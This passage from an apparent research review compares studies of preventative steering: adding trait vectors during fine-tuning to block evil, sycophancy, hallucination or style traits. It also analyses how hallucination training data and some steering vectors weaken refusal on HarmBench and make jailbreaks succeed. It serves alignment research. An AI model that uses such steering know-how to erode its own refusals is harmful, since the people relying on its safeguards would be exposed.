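The sycophancy results are much harder to interpret because the direction of the change differs between tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the StrongREJECT score improved by 6 points, the XSTest score worsened by 17, and the HarmBench score did not change. Tang and colleagues highlight Llama, where harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, a relative increase of 46%.

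That increase could easily be chance. All the HarmBench percentages that the paper gives to one decimal place correspond to whole numbers out of 159, so harmful answers probably rose from 13 to 19. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the difference. Llama's rebound from 14.5% to 22.0% would be from 23 harmful answers to 35, which is also uncertain, especially since 14.5% is the lowest of 13 measurements. If the total is 159, the hallucination vector cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful answers from 115 to 7, a drop too large to be explained by sampling error.

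### How the training data had already weakened refusal

Much of the improvement may have come from undoing damage caused by training on the hallucination data. At a steering coefficient of 0, models trained on that data answered far more harmful requests than models trained on the sycophancy data. On HarmBench, the rates were 61% versus 8% for Llama, 72% versus 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 91% versus 48% for Qwen2.5-14B.

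Tang and colleagues didn't run these tests on the original models, so we can't tell from the audit how much of the weakness came from the training. But each pair of fine-tuned models started from the same original. The two Llama rates, 8% and 61%, are 53 points apart, so at least one of the two datasets must have changed the rate by 26 points or more. The hallucination data seems the more likely cause. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and reports a similar effect from inference-time steering in its own experiments.

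A plausible explanation is that training on invented answers teaches a model never to decline, so it may also answer questions it should refuse. If the vector supplies this readiness to answer during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the model still refuses those questions. The model could still learn to make things up in other ways, which would explain why the hallucination score stayed so high.

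If this is right, a vector that overshoots could also make the finished model refuse more than the original did, a loss of capability that MMLU probably wouldn't detect. The audit can't rule this out because Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest. Running the harmless prompts would be a simple check, and testing the original models would show whether 4.4% is a return to normal or an overshoot.

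Training on the same data with a random vector of the same length would show whether the hallucination direction matters at all.

Research on inference-time steering suggests that trait vectors overlap with refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors pointing away from refusal make jailbreaks more successful. For example, adding a sycophancy vector to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made two kinds of jailbreak work better. Preventative steering should instead strengthen refusal, since training counteracts what the vector adds, but Tang and colleagues' sycophancy results on Qwen2.5-14B don't show a consistent gain in refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes removing the part of a vector that harms refusal while keeping the vector's intended effect at inference. A developer could try the same with a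 vector used in training, though removing that part might also have left Tang and colleagues' hallucination-trained models answering harmful requests.

### Where suppression succeeds and fails

Grant and colleagues tested more traits than the audit did, again steering at a single layer. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The coefficients differ because the researchers chose them, where they could, based on how well the model still learned a harmless habit from the same data.

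| Trait | Coefficient | Original model | Fine-tuned without steering | Fine-tuned with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Pirate speech | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Capital letters | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Optimism | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 |

Steering completely blocked the three style traits, and the steered models' answers were more coherent than the unsteered models'. It was much less effective against evil and sycophancy, and least effective against hallucination, even though hallucination had the highest steering coefficient. The optimism vector left the model less optimistic than it was before fine-tuning, as the toy model predicts when the vector supplies more than fitting the data requires.

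These scores don't show that style is always easier to block, because a coefficient of 2 isn't equally strong for every trait. The Spanish and capitals vectors made the training text much harder to predict even at small coefficients, so they probably disturbed the model more than the evil vector did.

The same pattern appears when the model already has the trait. A second round of fine-tuning with the vector present lowered pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and capital letters from 97.8 to 25.1. Hallucination was the only trait that didn't fall.

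A vector can protect against a trait it wasn't made for. The evil vector at a coefficient of 5 lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector did little against evil. This could help a developer who guesses the wrong trait, but only if the vector they chose also works against the trait that appears.

Grant and colleagues also trained three other models on the evil data:

| Model | Without steering | With steering (coefficient) | With a coefficient of 9 |
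|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 (2) | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 (2) | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 (3) | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 (6) | 23.1 |

Steering with a coefficient of 9 lowered Llama's evil score further, from 55.8 to 23.1, but coherence fell to 78.6, compared with 90.6 without steering. A single inoculation prompt did better on both measures, with an evil score of 0.9 and a coherence of 96.6.

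Preventative steering doesn't necessarily get weaker as models grow. Steering coefficients aren't comparable between models, and in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments an evil vector nearly eliminated broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their training data contained bad advice and insecure code, though, not openly evil answers.

Refusal caused a different kind of failure in Qwen3-4B. To make the evil vector, Grant and colleagues asked the model to answer as an evil assistant, but none of its 1,000 answers was evil, and nearly all were refusals. The resulting vector separated refusing from answering, and adding it during training gave no protection. They got a working vector only by recording Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers that Qwen2.5-14B had written. Well-behaved models may often need this workaround, and a developer who didn't check for refusals could mistake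 a refusal vector for an evil vector and add it during training.

Hallucination steering failed in Qwen3-4B. The hallucination score was 99.2 without steering and 98.5 with a coefficient of 3, which is no better in practice than the 99.4 with a random vector. The same coefficient lowered the pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5, so the method did work in this model. Before training, the gradient already pointed away from the hallucination vector, so training on the data wasn't pushing the model in that direction. Qwen3-4B must have learned to hallucinate in some other way.

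Inoculation prompts lowered the hallucination score to 56.3 in Qwen3-4B and 60.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, so some defense against the data was possible. Those scores are still high, but the prompts clearly affected something that the vectors at one layer did not.

### One layer or every layer

Runjin Chen and Arditi brought the hallucination score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct back to about 20 with a coefficient of 1.25. On the same model, Tang and colleagues still had a score of 77.3 with a coefficient of 3, and Grant and colleagues still had 86.0 with a coefficient of 9. The fact-learning experiment differed from the other two in the layers steered and the training data.

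Runjin Chen and Arditi steered at all 28 layers, which could shift activations much more than steering at one layer. Suppose a trait vector is 1 unit long at the first layer, 2 at the second and 3 at the third, all in the same direction. Steering only the third layer shifts its activation by 3, but steering all three shifts it by 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, because earlier additions stay in the residual stream. If the pattern continued to layer 20, the shift there would be 210 instead of 20.

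An experimenter can avoid this buildup by adding at each layer only the difference between that layer's vector and the previous layer's. In the example, that means adding 1 unit three times, for a total shift of 3. Runjin Chen and Arditi don't say in their post which version they used. With their coefficient of 1.25, the push at layer 20 could therefore have been about as strong as single-layer steering at 1.25, or many times stronger.

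Steering every layer could help even if the total steering is no stronger, because it starts at an earlier layer. When Grant and colleagues added the evil vector at one layer, it turned the training push away from evil at that layer and later ones, but not at earlier layers, which could still learn part of the trait.

Grant and colleagues' only experiment with steering at every layer fits this idea. They measured how three inoculation prompts shifted the activations at each layer, then added those shifts as vectors at every layer during training on the evil data. At a coefficient of 1, the finished model had an evil score of 13.0, compared with 63.3 for the ordinary evil vector at layer 20 with the same coefficient. However, the vectors were different, and the researchers warn that adding the full shift at every layer may compound its effect. They ran the experiment to study how prompts work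 and didn't test whether the steering reduced capability.

Results from inference-time steering are a poor guide to steering during training. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a single well-chosen layer is enough to control personality in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of the five layers tested, layer 20 had the strongest effect for eight of ten traits. But even if adding a vector at layer 20 produces a trait at inference, adding it there during training may not stop the model from learning that trait in the weights of other layers.

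The training data could explain the disagreement equally well, because examples written to show hallucination are probably harder to defend against than true facts. Grant and colleagues found that steering against evil worked much better when the training data was milder. A vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2 lowered the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 for moderately evil answers, but the same steering left it at 33.3 for the most extreme ones.

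The way to separate these explanations is to cross the two kinds of data with the two kinds of steering. The three studies fill only half of the table for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training data | Vector at one layer | Vector at all 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new facts | – | about 20 |
| Answers that show hallucination | 77.3 (layer 16), 86.0 (layer 20) | – |

If steering a single layer returns the score to about 20 on the new facts, the difference in data explains most of the disagreement. If steering every layer also works on the hallucinated answers, the number of layers explains most of it. Both could be true, or the method could need both easy data and many layers.

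The four runs would have to share everything else, because other details of the set-up evidently affect the score. Tang and colleagues and Grant and colleagues both steered Qwen2.5-7B against sycophancy at layer 20, but the first group's steered model scored 59.8 at a coefficient of 3 and the second group's scored 37.1 at a coefficient of 2. Some other part of the set-up, such as the training settings or the system prompt, must account for the difference.

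Each run should also cover a range of coefficients and include MMLU, open questions about old facts, and harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. If steering suppresses hallucination only when applied at every layer, these tests would show whether the strength needed to suppress it also harms the model's other abilities.
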